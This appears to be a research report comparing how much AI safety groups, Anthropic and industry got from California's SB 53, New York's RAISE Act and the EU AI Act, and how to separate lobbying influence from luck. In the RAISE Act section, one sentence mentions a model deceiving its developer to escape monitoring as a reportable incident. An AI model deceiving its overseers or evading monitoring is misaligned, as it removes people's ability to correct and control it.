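The reversion point here is having no law, because rejecting SB 53 wouldn't have brought SB 1047 back. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 shows how much less the legislature passed in 2025 than in 2024.

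### What opponents and Anthropic got from SB 53

The Assembly committee says legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Between the bill's first vote and the signed law, they removed audits due to begin in 2030, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited most reportable incidents to those that cause harm. These three changes lowered the sponsors' score by two points. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but neither change affects the codes.

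The opponents' score also depends on the date of the demands used. In a September 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still asked for changes that included a focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, more flexible reporting deadlines and at least 60 days to correct violations before penalties. The signed law contains none of these, so a coder who used only that letter would score the associations close to 0. Yet they thanked Wiener in the same letter for improving the bill, and they had avoided the customer checks and shutdown duties that the Chamber had complained about in 2024.

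Anthropic did better on SB 53 than on SB 1047. SB 53 meets about 4.5 of the six main requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter, for a score of about 0.75. As Anthropic asked, the law has no Frontier Model Division, price rules or customer checks, and it limits enforcement mostly to publishing, honesty and whether companies follow their own frameworks. It partly narrows whistleblower protection but lacks the requested clause linking liability to the quality of a company's protocol. SB 53 also meets Anthropic's minor requests for a 15-day reporting deadline and for leaving out contractors.

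But five of the six main requests were to remove or narrow something, and having no law would also have satisfied those five. No law would therefore score 5 out of 6, or 0.83, which suggests that Anthropic should have preferred it to SB 53. Anthropic instead endorsed SB 53, and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The July letter explains why, since it shows that Anthropic wanted to keep the requirement for safety protocols, which it considered part of SB 1047's "safety core". A list of requested amendments can omit what an organisation wants to keep.

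### Whether the sponsors asked for less in 2025

The scores for SB 53 assume that the sponsors still wanted everything in SB 1047. If they had lowered their demands by 2025, their score would be higher for the same law.

| Assumption about the sponsors' demands in 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Everything on the list of eight issues | 3 out of 8, or 0.38 |
| No demand for a shutdown capability or oversight body | 3 out of 6, or 0.50 |
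| No demand for audits either | 3 out of 5, or 0.60 |
| Exactly what the signed bill contains | 1 |

Some evidence suggests that the sponsors asked for less in 2025 than in 2024. Encode sponsored SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement and a state board, and then SB 53, which included neither. The Assembly committee calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". After a veto, sponsors have an obvious reason to request only what the governor is likely to sign.

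This doesn't show that Encode wanted less. The group of sponsors had changed, and Wiener may have decided what was realistic before the sponsors could ask for more. The audits also stayed in the bill until late, so treating the demand for them as abandoned would hide a defeat. The sponsors may have supported the final bill because they preferred a weaker law to another year without one, so their support isn't evidence that they were happy with every cut.

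For Encode, the most reasonable range is 0.38 to 0.50. The lower figure comes from treating SB 1047 as Encode's maximal position, and the higher one from treating the earlier version of SB 53 as its tactical position. The Secure AI Project didn't sponsor SB 1047, so that bill is weaker evidence of what it wanted, and 0.50 is easier to defend. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047. It scores 0 on the resulting law and should have no score for SB 53 unless it made separate demands of the legislature in 2025.

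## New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to replace most of it in the new year. A coder who uses the December text will score duties that developers won't have when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53, so it's also unclear how many separate successes the safety groups had in the two states.

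### Chapter amendments

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate a chapter amendment, a second act that changes the first. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the governor agrees on the changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, and signs the original bill in return. The changes can be technical or can substantially weaken the bill.

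The governor can also wait until late December to request a controversial bill from the legislature. Legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, but Hochul did not request it until 22 December, and then vetoed it. Sponsors therefore have to bargain knowing that the governor may veto their bill after months of waiting.

The RAISE Act passed the Senate 58 to 1 on 12 June 2025 but reached Hochul only on 9 December, according to PolicyRisk's *S 6953*. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. Legislators thought it far too weak, but they accepted California's wording as the base and won back some of their own provisions.

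Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced the agreement to change it. She approved the bill on the condition that the legislature formally pass the changes, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

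### Which text takes effect

The amending act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is the text to score because it repeals the article that the June bill added to state law and replaces it with a new one. It also sets the start date of 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the act on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

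The June bill was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists it as in force from 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amending act eight days later, so the June text seems to have been in force for about a week. The tracker's date may be technically right, but a coder can't use it to determine what developers must do in 2027.

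Even the approval memo is an imperfect guide to the amended act. It said developers had to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, but under the act the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

### Whose demands to score

Encode and the Secure AI Project backed the RAISE Act, but their support shows only that they wanted it to pass. Most of the supporters' demands scored below therefore come from the June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The exceptions are the demand for an oversight office, which comes from the final text, and the demand for audits, which comes from earlier drafts. Those drafts contained third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

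This report uses Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, as its industry comparison. In a statement on the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The deal was already done by then, so the statement is weak evidence of what the association wanted, which may have been no law at all.

### Scores at passage and after amendment

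The codes in the table are illustrative.

| Issue | Demand | June 2025 bill | Code | Amended act | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every developer that has spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | As demanded | 1 | Main duties only for frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 0.5 |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | As demanded | 1 | No ban | 0 |
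| Safety plans | Developers publish and follow a plan | As demanded | 1 | As demanded, with ten required subjects | 1 |
| Audits | Independent audits | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Incident deadline | Report within 72 hours | As demanded | 1 | 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger | 1 |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | As demanded | 1 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 0.5 |
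| Oversight office | A new state office oversees developers and writes rules | None | 0 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 |
| Total out of 7 | | | 5 | | 4 |

The supporters' score fell from 0.71 at passage to 0.57 after amendment. They lost two points on coverage, dangerous models and penalties, and gained one for the new office.

The most serious change was the loss of the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the amended act, a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model, and the attorney general can fine it for breaking its own framework. But the act doesn't forbid a risky release that the framework allows.

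Half a point is also too small for the change in coverage. The June bill would have imposed every duty on a start-up that has spent $150 million on training but has little revenue. Under the amended act, the start-up must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. City & State adds that a test based on computing costs would have covered more companies from countries such as China, where AI developers tend to have lower revenue.

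The amended act keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer incidents. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, it is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can still be reportable even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If a coder added the range of reportable incidents as an eighth issue, the June bill would get a 1 on that issue and an overall score of 0.75, while the amended act would get a 0.5 and an overall score of 0.56.

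One change not shown in the table favored the bill's supporters. The June bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The oversight office row is the most open to dispute. The June bill had no such office, so endorsing that bill is not evidence that a safety group wanted one. If the coder leaves the row blank, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.50. The bill's legislative sponsors, however, did want an office and had hoped it would have broader powers, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

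Tech:NYC also scores about 0.57 on the amended act if its demand was that New York go no further than California. It got what it asked for on coverage, dangerous models and audits, part of what it asked for on safety plans and penalties, and nothing on the deadline or the office. It would have scored 0.36 on the June bill.

The reversion point (the outcome without a deal) changed when Hochul signed the June bill. Before then, it was probably a veto and no law, and supporters gained four points from that baseline. Once she had signed, the June text was law and would have stayed in place if the legislature had refused to amend it. Compared with that text, the amending act lowered the supporters' score by a point. The first comparison is fairer to the campaign as a whole, since Hochul signed the bill only because legislators had promised to change it.

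### Stopping at the vote or the signing

A researcher who scored the bill as it passed in June would credit the supporters with a ban on dangerous releases and fines ten times larger than those in the final law, and would miss the oversight office. The total would be off by only one point because some of the errors cancel out, but four of the seven codes would be wrong.

Scorers can go wrong even more easily if they rely on news coverage of the signing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) is accurate as a headline, but it doesn't mention that the legislature was about to rewrite the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events enabled by their systems. But the amended act allows fines for failures such as not filing reports, making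 false statements and not following frameworks, and it doesn't give victims a right to sue.

Lawyers also mixed up the versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the lower fines from the December deal alongside an annual independent audit, which is in neither the June bill nor the amended act. The firm later added a note about the coming amendments. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also described audit duties and gave a start date of 1 July 2027. A coder who trusted either alert on audits would raise the supporters' final score from 0.57 to 0.71.

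Loring (2026) states at the top of *New York's RAISE Act* which text he is analysing and how it differs from "the statute as literally enacted". A coding sheet should do the same and give the bill number and version date beside every code.

Scores for the RAISE Act also need a cut-off date, because the new office can write rules. In September 2026 Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A possible rule shouldn't count as a success. It's also unclear whether the Act would let the office impose this requirement. The Act lets the office write rules to implement existing duties and consider further reporting or publication requirements.

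The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. This gives supporters some of the outside scrutiny that audits would have provided. Audits are still coded 0 because the Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but a note beside the code should mention the centre.

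### Double counting with California

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework. New York's legislators took most of the wording from a compromise California had already reached, so counting one success in each state would make a safety group appear to have won the demand twice. The next table scores SB 53 on the same seven demands and shows separately what New York added.

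| Issue | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Added by New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dangerous models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety plans | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Audits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident deadline | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oversight office | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 7 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

SB 53 gets 0.5 for the deadline because it meets the 72-hour demand only when someone's life is in imminent danger.

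Adding the two totals gives 6.5 points, but this counts the 2.5 points for the shared terms twice. If those terms are counted once, the supporters have 4 points, of which they first obtained 2.5 in California and New York added 1.5. Averaging the two totals doesn't solve the problem, because the shared terms still count twice while New York's additions count once.

Double counting can exaggerate failure as well. Neither law requires audits or bans dangerous releases, so a simple count would record four defeats. That count would leave out that New York's legislature voted to ban dangerous releases, then gave up the ban when it accepted California's text as the base.

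The two laws are best reported as a linked pair, with one line for the shared terms and another for the differences, including clauses on which New York did worse. MultiState points out that SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, whereas the final RAISE Act doesn't. Adding whistleblower protection to the table would reduce New York's net advantage from 1.5 points to 1. A researcher who uses the laws to estimate how often safety groups succeed should count the pair as closer to one case than two.

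The sponsors thought the additions mattered greatly. Assembly member Alex Bores told City & State that they had "moved it beyond SB 53" and proved that a state could go further than California's law. Senator Andrew Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Berman and Oberfield, however, concluded that the Act did not go substantively further than SB 53. The table supports Bores more than Berman and Oberfield, because the Act's shorter deadline and its office that can write rules are real differences. Gounardes' claim is harder to accept because the Act lacks whistleblower protection.

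### The case for counting New York separately

Extending a rule to a second state can reasonably be counted as a gain, even if the wording is identical. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, so supporters had to win a separate decision from a different government. If California repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down, the duties in New York's law would remain. New York's attorney general could also act against a company that California chose to leave alone. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

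A second state's law can also make the first state's rules more useful. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports. Regulators in each state could then learn about incidents reported only in another state.

These benefits vary by clause. People in New York can already read any framework a company publishes online for California, so a second duty to publish adds little beyond another enforcer. A separate power to impose fines adds more. The alignment with California's law also suited companies, which is why Tech:NYC welcomed it.

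A measure of how much legal protection exists should count New York separately, perhaps with a lower weight for duties that companies already have, but a measure of how often legislators independently granted a safety group's demands should count the shared terms only once. A coder can publish the RAISE Act's full score of 4 out of 7 and note that 2.5 of those points match SB 53.

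## Telling influence from luck

Supporters of the RAISE Act scored 4 out of 7 on the final law, but New York's legislators might have granted some of those points without hearing from any safety group. The same doubt applies to every score in this comparison. Political scientists describe this problem with a simple equation and have several research designs that reduce it.

### Barry's equation

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry divided success into luck and decisiveness. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability.

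success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose a safety group wants a law to require incident reports. The demand has a 70% chance of success if the group lobbies and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The 60% is luck, and the other 10 percentage points are the group's own effect. If lobbying never backfires, the group would expect seven successes over ten such laws, six of which would have happened anyway. The chance that any one success depended on lobbying is therefore one in seven, or about 14%.

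The final text of a law doesn't show how much of a group's success came from its influence and how much from luck, meaning the chance that it would have got what it wanted without lobbying. A coder who finds the reporting duty in the law records a 1. The score would be the same if luck had been 0.7 and the group had achieved nothing, or if luck had been 0.1 and lobbying had accounted for nearly all of the success. Scoring many similar issues would give an estimate of success, but estimating luck requires cases in which the group didn't lobby. Woll (2016), writing about the financial industry, warns against "tautological statements that infer power from outcome".

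*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) applies the equation to voting and shows that it holds for any voting rule and any pattern of votes. A voter is successful if the result matches their vote, and decisive if changing their vote would have changed the result. If three committee members vote at random and the majority decides, each member is successful 75% of the time and decisive 50% of the time, so each is successful through luck 25% of the time. If two of the members always vote the same way as the third, the third is always successful and never decisive.

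Barry defines an actor's power by how much opposition it can overcome. A group that could win over hostile legislators may still have little effect on a bill if the legislators already agree with the group. A good estimate of a group's decisiveness on SB 53 would therefore not show how it would do in a less sympathetic legislature.

### Groups that are lucky again and again

The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "systematic luck" for cases where a group regularly gets what it wants without acting, because of how society works. According to Lukes and Haglund, his main example is business owners in capitalist countries, who benefit because elections discourage governments from disrupting the economy. Lukes and Haglund object that this is power, because businesses constrain politicians simply by carrying on with business, and how much they do so varies between countries because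 of past political choices. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), Dowding defends the distinction between luck and power as useful for empirical research.

For someone measuring lobbying, the dispute is largely about what "without trying" means. If an AI company ignores a bill, legislators may still soften it because they fear losing the company's investment. A scorer measuring the effect of the company's lobbying on this bill would call that luck, while one measuring the effect of its position in the economy would call it power. The same choice arises for safety groups. A legislator who read the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2023 may have favoured safety rules in 2025 without any further contact. The scorer would count that support as luck when comparing it with FLI staying out of that year's bill, but as influence when comparing it with a world in which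 FLI never existed.

Researchers have to choose one of these comparisons and say which they used. The narrower one is easier to investigate because they can sometimes find similar bills on which a group didn't lobby. The broader one would require a similar world without the group, which they can't observe.

### What chance alone would produce

If a group published eight demands and then did nothing, and legislators decided each demand by tossing a coin, there would be 256 equally likely results. The group would get at least six of its demands in 37 of them (28 results with six, 8 with seven and 1 with all eight), or 14.5% of the time. Among ten such groups with unrelated demands, there is a 79% chance that at least one would do that well. A researcher who chooses the most successful group for a case study may therefore be choosing the luckiest.

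The 50% chance in the coin toss is only a convenient starting point. If each demand had a 30% chance of being met, the passive group would win six or more only 1% of the time, and if each had a 70% chance, it would do so 55% of the time. Six out of eight is therefore much more impressive if the group's demands were unpopular than if most legislators already supported them.

Groups that want new rules probably start with worse odds than groups that don't. A Californian bill needs the approval of the Assembly, the Senate and the governor. If each decided by tossing a coin, the bill would become law one time in eight, and a trade association that wanted no law would get its way seven times in eight without doing anything. FLI's score of 3.5 out of 8 on the AI Act is slightly below the average of 4 that coin tosses would give, but FLI may still have had influence, because most proposals for new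 duties have less than an even chance of being adopted.

Issues within one law are also not independent, which makes high and low scores more common. Suppose legislators settle the eight demands in four pairs, granting or refusing both demands in a pair together. The chance of winning six or more rises from 14.5% to 31%. If they settle all eight in one vote, it rises to 50%. More generally, the spread of the number of wins is:

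standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of issues, p is the chance of winning each one, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For eight issues, each with a 50% chance of a win, the standard deviation is 1.4 wins if the issues are independent and 2.5 if the correlation is 0.3. With that correlation, six wins, two more than expected, would be well within the normal range.

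Eight rows in a table may represent only four or five separate decisions, because one decision can affect several rows. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 alone cut the sponsors' score from 5.5 points to 0. In the AI Act, FLI's codes for the compute threshold, risk assessment and incident reporting all depend partly on the legislators' choice to reserve the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

### Rival causes in the four texts

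A chance baseline treats luck as random, but legislators act for reasons. The table gives an illustrative judgement of how well four rival causes explain the points that safety groups scored. The judgement for SB 1047 applies to the bill that the legislature passed.

| Rival cause | EU AI Act chapter | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators' own views | Strong: Voss had already suggested a version of FLI's main recommendation | Plausible: Wiener wrote the bill | Plausible: Wiener wrote this bill too | Strong on the oversight office, which the bill's authors wanted |
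| Companies with the same demand | Weak on most duties | Strong on publishing safety protocols | Strong on most of what the sponsors got | Strong on the terms shared with California |
| Expert reports | Unclear | Weak: California's report came later | Strong on transparency and incident reports | Indirect, through SB 53 |
| Copying between jurisdictions | Weak: the EU acted first | Unclear | Partial: SB 53 drew on the AI Act | Strong: 2.5 of the 4 points match SB 53 |

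Legislators' own views are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas uses documents, a survey and interviews to study how the European Parliament shaped the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the preliminary findings, the Parliament negotiated the definition and got new provisions included, but its members drew on input from civil society, so even here the legislators' views and the groups' efforts overlap.

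Shared views can also make lobbying more effective. *Lobbying during government formations* examined advocates' letters to the people leading coalition talks. Advocates who were traditional allies of a party tended to gain more from requests that matched its preferences. A safety group that writes to a sympathetic senator may therefore get a result that neither the senator's views nor the letter would have produced alone. Barry's equation counts all of that extra gain as the group's decisiveness.

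The table leaves out public opinion because judging it would require polls on individual clauses. Wide support for regulating AI might explain why a state passed a law at all. It is much less likely to explain why the law set a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of a 15-day one, since few voters will have thought about the difference. Detailed clauses are therefore better places to look for influence, although companies and officials also pay the closest attention to them.

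SB 53's sponsors got 3 points out of 8, of which 2.5 came from published protocols, enforcement before harm, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Anthropic had accepted some version of all four in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, so these points are weaker evidence of the sponsors' influence than they would be if every large developer had fought the provisions. The letter doesn't show that Anthropic caused the provisions, and the company may have accepted them because safety groups had already made them hard to oppose.

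The expert report is a weaker alternative explanation for SB 53's contents than its timing suggests. SB 53 followed its advice on transparency and incident reports, but SB 1047 had included both a year earlier, so the sponsors didn't take these demands from the report. The experts may have reached the same conclusions independently, or the debate over SB 1047 may have influenced them.

If safety groups did persuade the experts, some of their influence came through the report. A researcher who subtracted everything the report explains would remove some of that influence along with the luck. Subtracting the effect of copying would cause the same problem, because a group that persuaded California's legislators deserves some credit when New York borrows the text, even if the group did nothing in New York.

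### Lobbying that prevents something worse

Preference attainment can also miss influence entirely. Suppose a draft bill is at 50 on a scale of strictness and a trade association asks legislators to cut it to 20. They would have agreed, but a safety group persuades them to leave the bill alone. The group's effect is 30 points, but it scores zero if the score is how much closer the final law is to the group's position than the draft was. If the group had prevented only half of the cut, the law would be at 35 and the group would score −15, even though the law would be 15 points stricter than it would have been without the group.

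This is counteractive lobbying, and it can hide both sides' influence. If the association's work lowers the chance of a clause from 60% to 30% and the safety group's work raises it back to 60%, the result is the same as if neither had lobbied. Each still had influence, because the chance would have differed by 30 points if only the other had lobbied. A comparison of heavily lobbied bills with bills that drew no lobbying would find no effect.

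In SB 1047, the customer checks and the whistleblower protections survived the August amendments despite Anthropic's requests to change them. The sponsors may have defended these clauses successfully, or legislators may never have considered changing them. The final bill doesn't show which happened, but an amendment that someone drafted and then withdrew would help to show it.

Groups also tend to lobby hardest when they expect to lose, which can make lobbying look counterproductive in statistical studies. De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, found that groups that lobbied in coalitions were less likely to get what they wanted. They suggest that coalitions may be a "weapon of the weak", used mainly by groups that fear defeat. The result therefore doesn't show that those groups would have done better alone.

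### Groups that hardly lobby

The most direct way to estimate luck is to look at groups that don't lobby. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) did this by surveying interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, asking how much they had lobbied and how closely policies matched their preferences on Covid-19 and other subjects. Larger organisations reported a closer match even when they lobbied little. On Covid-19 policy, business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage.

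The study interprets this as structural power, because decisions favoured some interests automatically. This supports the suspicion that a group can score well without doing anything, and that the score for doing nothing differs between groups. A small safety group and a large trade association with the same score may therefore have had very different amounts of luck.

But the leaders judged their own success, and a large organisation may be easier to satisfy or less willing to admit defeat. Groups that lobby little on one measure may also have shaped it years earlier. The pandemic was also unusual, because governments made decisions quickly and had urgent reasons to protect important industries. The result is a good reason to look for systematic luck in AI policy, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from a safety group's score.

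Junk and Hanegraaff describe a similar design in *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders?*, with surveys in nine European countries in 2020 and 2021. Their sample includes organisations that never lobbied and could benefit from others' efforts. They ask about influence and satisfaction separately, so a group can say it liked a policy without claiming credit for it. Researchers studying AI laws could ask the same two questions of every organisation on SB 53's list of 48 supporters, many of which probably did little more than sign.

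### Organisations with and without access

*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024), a preliminary study of 482 European Commission regulations from 2015 to 2023, compares organisations that had met senior Commission officials with organisations that hadn't. For each regulation, the Commission published a draft, took comments for four weeks and then adopted a final text. The draft showed what the Commission intended before it read the comments. This removes one kind of luck, because an organisation gets no credit for a demand that the draft already met.

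Logeart measured success in two ways, by looking for wording that appeared both in a comment and in the passages the Commission changed, and by asking the language model GPT-4 whether the changes reflected the comment. To make the comparison fairer, Logeart matched comments of similar length, complexity and language from similar kinds of organisation.

Access was associated with 22% to 29% higher odds of success, depending on the measure and the matching method. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 29% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 13% of comments succeeded without access, which is about the overall rate according to GPT-4, 29% higher odds would raise the figure to about 16%. Compared with organisations that had no meetings, those with one to three had no clear advantage, while those with nine or more had roughly 50% higher odds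 of success.

Logeart then used the change of Commission in December 2019 to investigate why access mattered. If meetings help through personal connections, only those with officials who stayed should matter, whereas anything an organisation learns about how the Commission works should remain useful after the officials it met leave. Past meetings with officials who stayed were associated with about 60% higher odds of success, while past meetings with officials who left had no clear effect. Meetings after the Commission adopted the regulation had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that organisations with access simply write better comments.

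This is the strongest design among these studies because it tests several explanations against one another, but it can't show that meetings caused success. Matching on length and language doesn't ensure that two comments asked for equally easy changes, and several organisations may have requested the same change. Officials who stayed may also have kept working on the same subjects, in which case they would also have kept what they had learned from an organisation. The regulations in the study didn't go through the Parliament or the Council, so the effect may be a different size for the AI Act.

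Researchers could apply the idea of turnover to AI laws. If a safety group got less of what it asked for in California after a friendly committee chair left, while its demands stayed the same, that would suggest the relationship had mattered. One such drop would be weak evidence, but similar drops in several states would be more convincing.

### Public opinion and lobbying success

De Bruycker and Colli studied public opinion as a rival cause. They took six EU climate issues on which pollsters had surveyed citizens in every member state, and identified 157 interest groups active on them. For the 109 with a clear position, they recorded whether the EU adopted stricter rules and whether the group had wanted them.

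A group had a 34% predicted chance of getting what it wanted when 40% of citizens supported its position, and an 85% chance when 60% did. Groups that spent more than €1 million a year on lobbying had an 87% chance, compared with 71% for those that spent up to €100,000. But bigger budgets were associated with greater success only when between 40% and 72% of citizens agreed with the group.

De Bruycker and Colli also asked policy experts from interest groups which organisations had been influential. Groups with more public support were not significantly more likely to be named. De Bruycker and Colli conclude that policymakers were probably responding to the public, and that groups on the popular side benefited. In Barry's terms, public support increased the groups' luck without clearly increasing their decisiveness. If the same is true of AI, a safety group with popular demands could score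 well on preference attainment while having little effect of its own.

Although the sample has 109 groups, there are at most 12 combinations of issue and side to explain, because every group on the same side of the same issue got the same result. The EU adopted binding rules on five of the six issues, so nearly every success belonged to a group that wanted stricter policy. Only 17 experts answered the survey on these issues. The difference between attainment and reputation is still informative, because one would expect it if popular groups were getting lucky.

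Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, compare preference attainment with self-perceived influence and reputation, using consultation documents and a survey of 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. Using all three measures for AI safety groups would at least identify suspicious cases, such as a group that scores high on preference attainment but that nobody, including the group itself, considers influential.

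### Tracing the AI Act and interviewing experts

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) used process tracing to explain why EU legislators relaxed their plans for general-purpose models between June and December 2023. Wang divided the negotiations from June 2022 onward into three stages and checked rival explanations against policy documents, company papers, meeting records and news reports.

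The thesis credits smaller European companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Large American companies had lobbied intensively before June 2023, yet the text became stricter. From mid-2023, the European companies got heavily involved, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy changed their positions. Wang argues that these companies had better access to their own governments, more credible information and values closer to the EU's, including its wish for technological independence.

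The timing fits, and the argument sensibly accounts for the earlier failure of the companies with the largest lobbying budgets. But other things changed in mid-2023. The Parliament had settled its position and now had to negotiate with governments that wanted a softer law. Those governments may also have wanted to protect a promising national industry without much encouragement from it. American companies were still lobbying for lighter rules too, so the demand did not come only from European ones.

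Wang also overstates how far legislators retreated, and a process tracer has to describe an outcome accurately before explaining it. The thesis describes the December deal as leaving most general-purpose models to self-regulation, whereas Article 53 puts binding duties on most of their developers. On the eight issues scored for FLI, the Parliament's June position and the final Act differed by only half a point, though other issues might show a larger retreat.

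Wang and Palaskas emphasise different actors partly because they explain different outcomes. Palaskas asks how duties for general-purpose models got into the Act, and Wang asks why those duties became weaker, so both could be right. Neither isolates the effect of AI safety groups, which would require tracing a particular clause from FLI's papers to the negotiators who adopted it.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews to study how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The interviewees, who spoke in January and February 2024, were experts from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Most interviewees did not think that industry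 had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, where capture means that industry's influence has put private interests ahead of the public's.

These numbers show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The interviewers also showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. And the interviews took place before any of the three American legislatures voted on the bills in this comparison. The numbers are most useful for deciding where to look for influence. If agenda-setting is as common as these experts believe, much of industry's influence happens before there is a clause to score, and a study of amendments to SB 53 would miss it.

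### Why a rising score doesn't mean rising influence

Scores alone can't show whether a safety group has become more influential, because luck also affects them. Suppose a group scores 0.4 on a law from 2023 and 0.6 on one from 2025. If luck accounted for 0.1 of the first score and 0.5 of the second, the part due to the group fell from 0.3 to 0.1.

Encode scored 0 on California's SB 1047 in 2024 and between 0.38 and 0.50 on the state's SB 53 in 2025. By then its demands may have shrunk, Anthropic had gone from requesting major amendments to endorsing a bill, and Newsom's experts had recommended some of the same measures. Each of these changes could have raised Encode's score even if Encode had become no better at persuading legislators.

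Baselines can change even faster. In 2023, EU negotiators discussing general-purpose models had no comparable law to copy. When New York's governor opened negotiations over the RAISE Act in late 2025, she could start from SB 53, which already met 2.5 of the supporters' seven demands. If she had insisted on that text and legislators had accepted it, a safety group that did nothing in New York would still have scored 0.36.

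A coder can remove part of the problem by scoring both laws on the same list of demands. The coder can also compare the change in the group's score with the change for a similar group that didn't lobby on either law. If the lobbying group's score rose by 0.2 and the other group's by 0.15, the remaining 0.05 is a better estimate of the change in influence. This works only if luck changed by the same amount for both groups. That assumption is hard to defend for AI safety groups, because the technology has given legislators new reasons to listen to them in particular.

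### Evidence that would support a causal claim

The case with 0.7 and 0.6 also shows how much evidence a causal claim needs. Once the demand has succeeded, the odds that lobbying made the difference are 0.1 to 0.6, or 1 to 6. Finding the clause in the law doesn't change these odds, since it would be there either way. Suppose a researcher finds an email that would be ten times as likely to exist if the group had made the difference. The odds become 10 to 6, a probability of about 63%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 94%.

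Strong evidence is therefore evidence that would be surprising if the group had merely been lucky. Four kinds would help most:

- a dated draft or memo showing that the decision-makers had planned something else
- a specific request from the group, made before they changed their minds and different from what others were asking for
- an account of the change from someone with no reason to flatter the group, such as an official or an opponent
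- a similar bill on which the group didn't lobby and the clause failed

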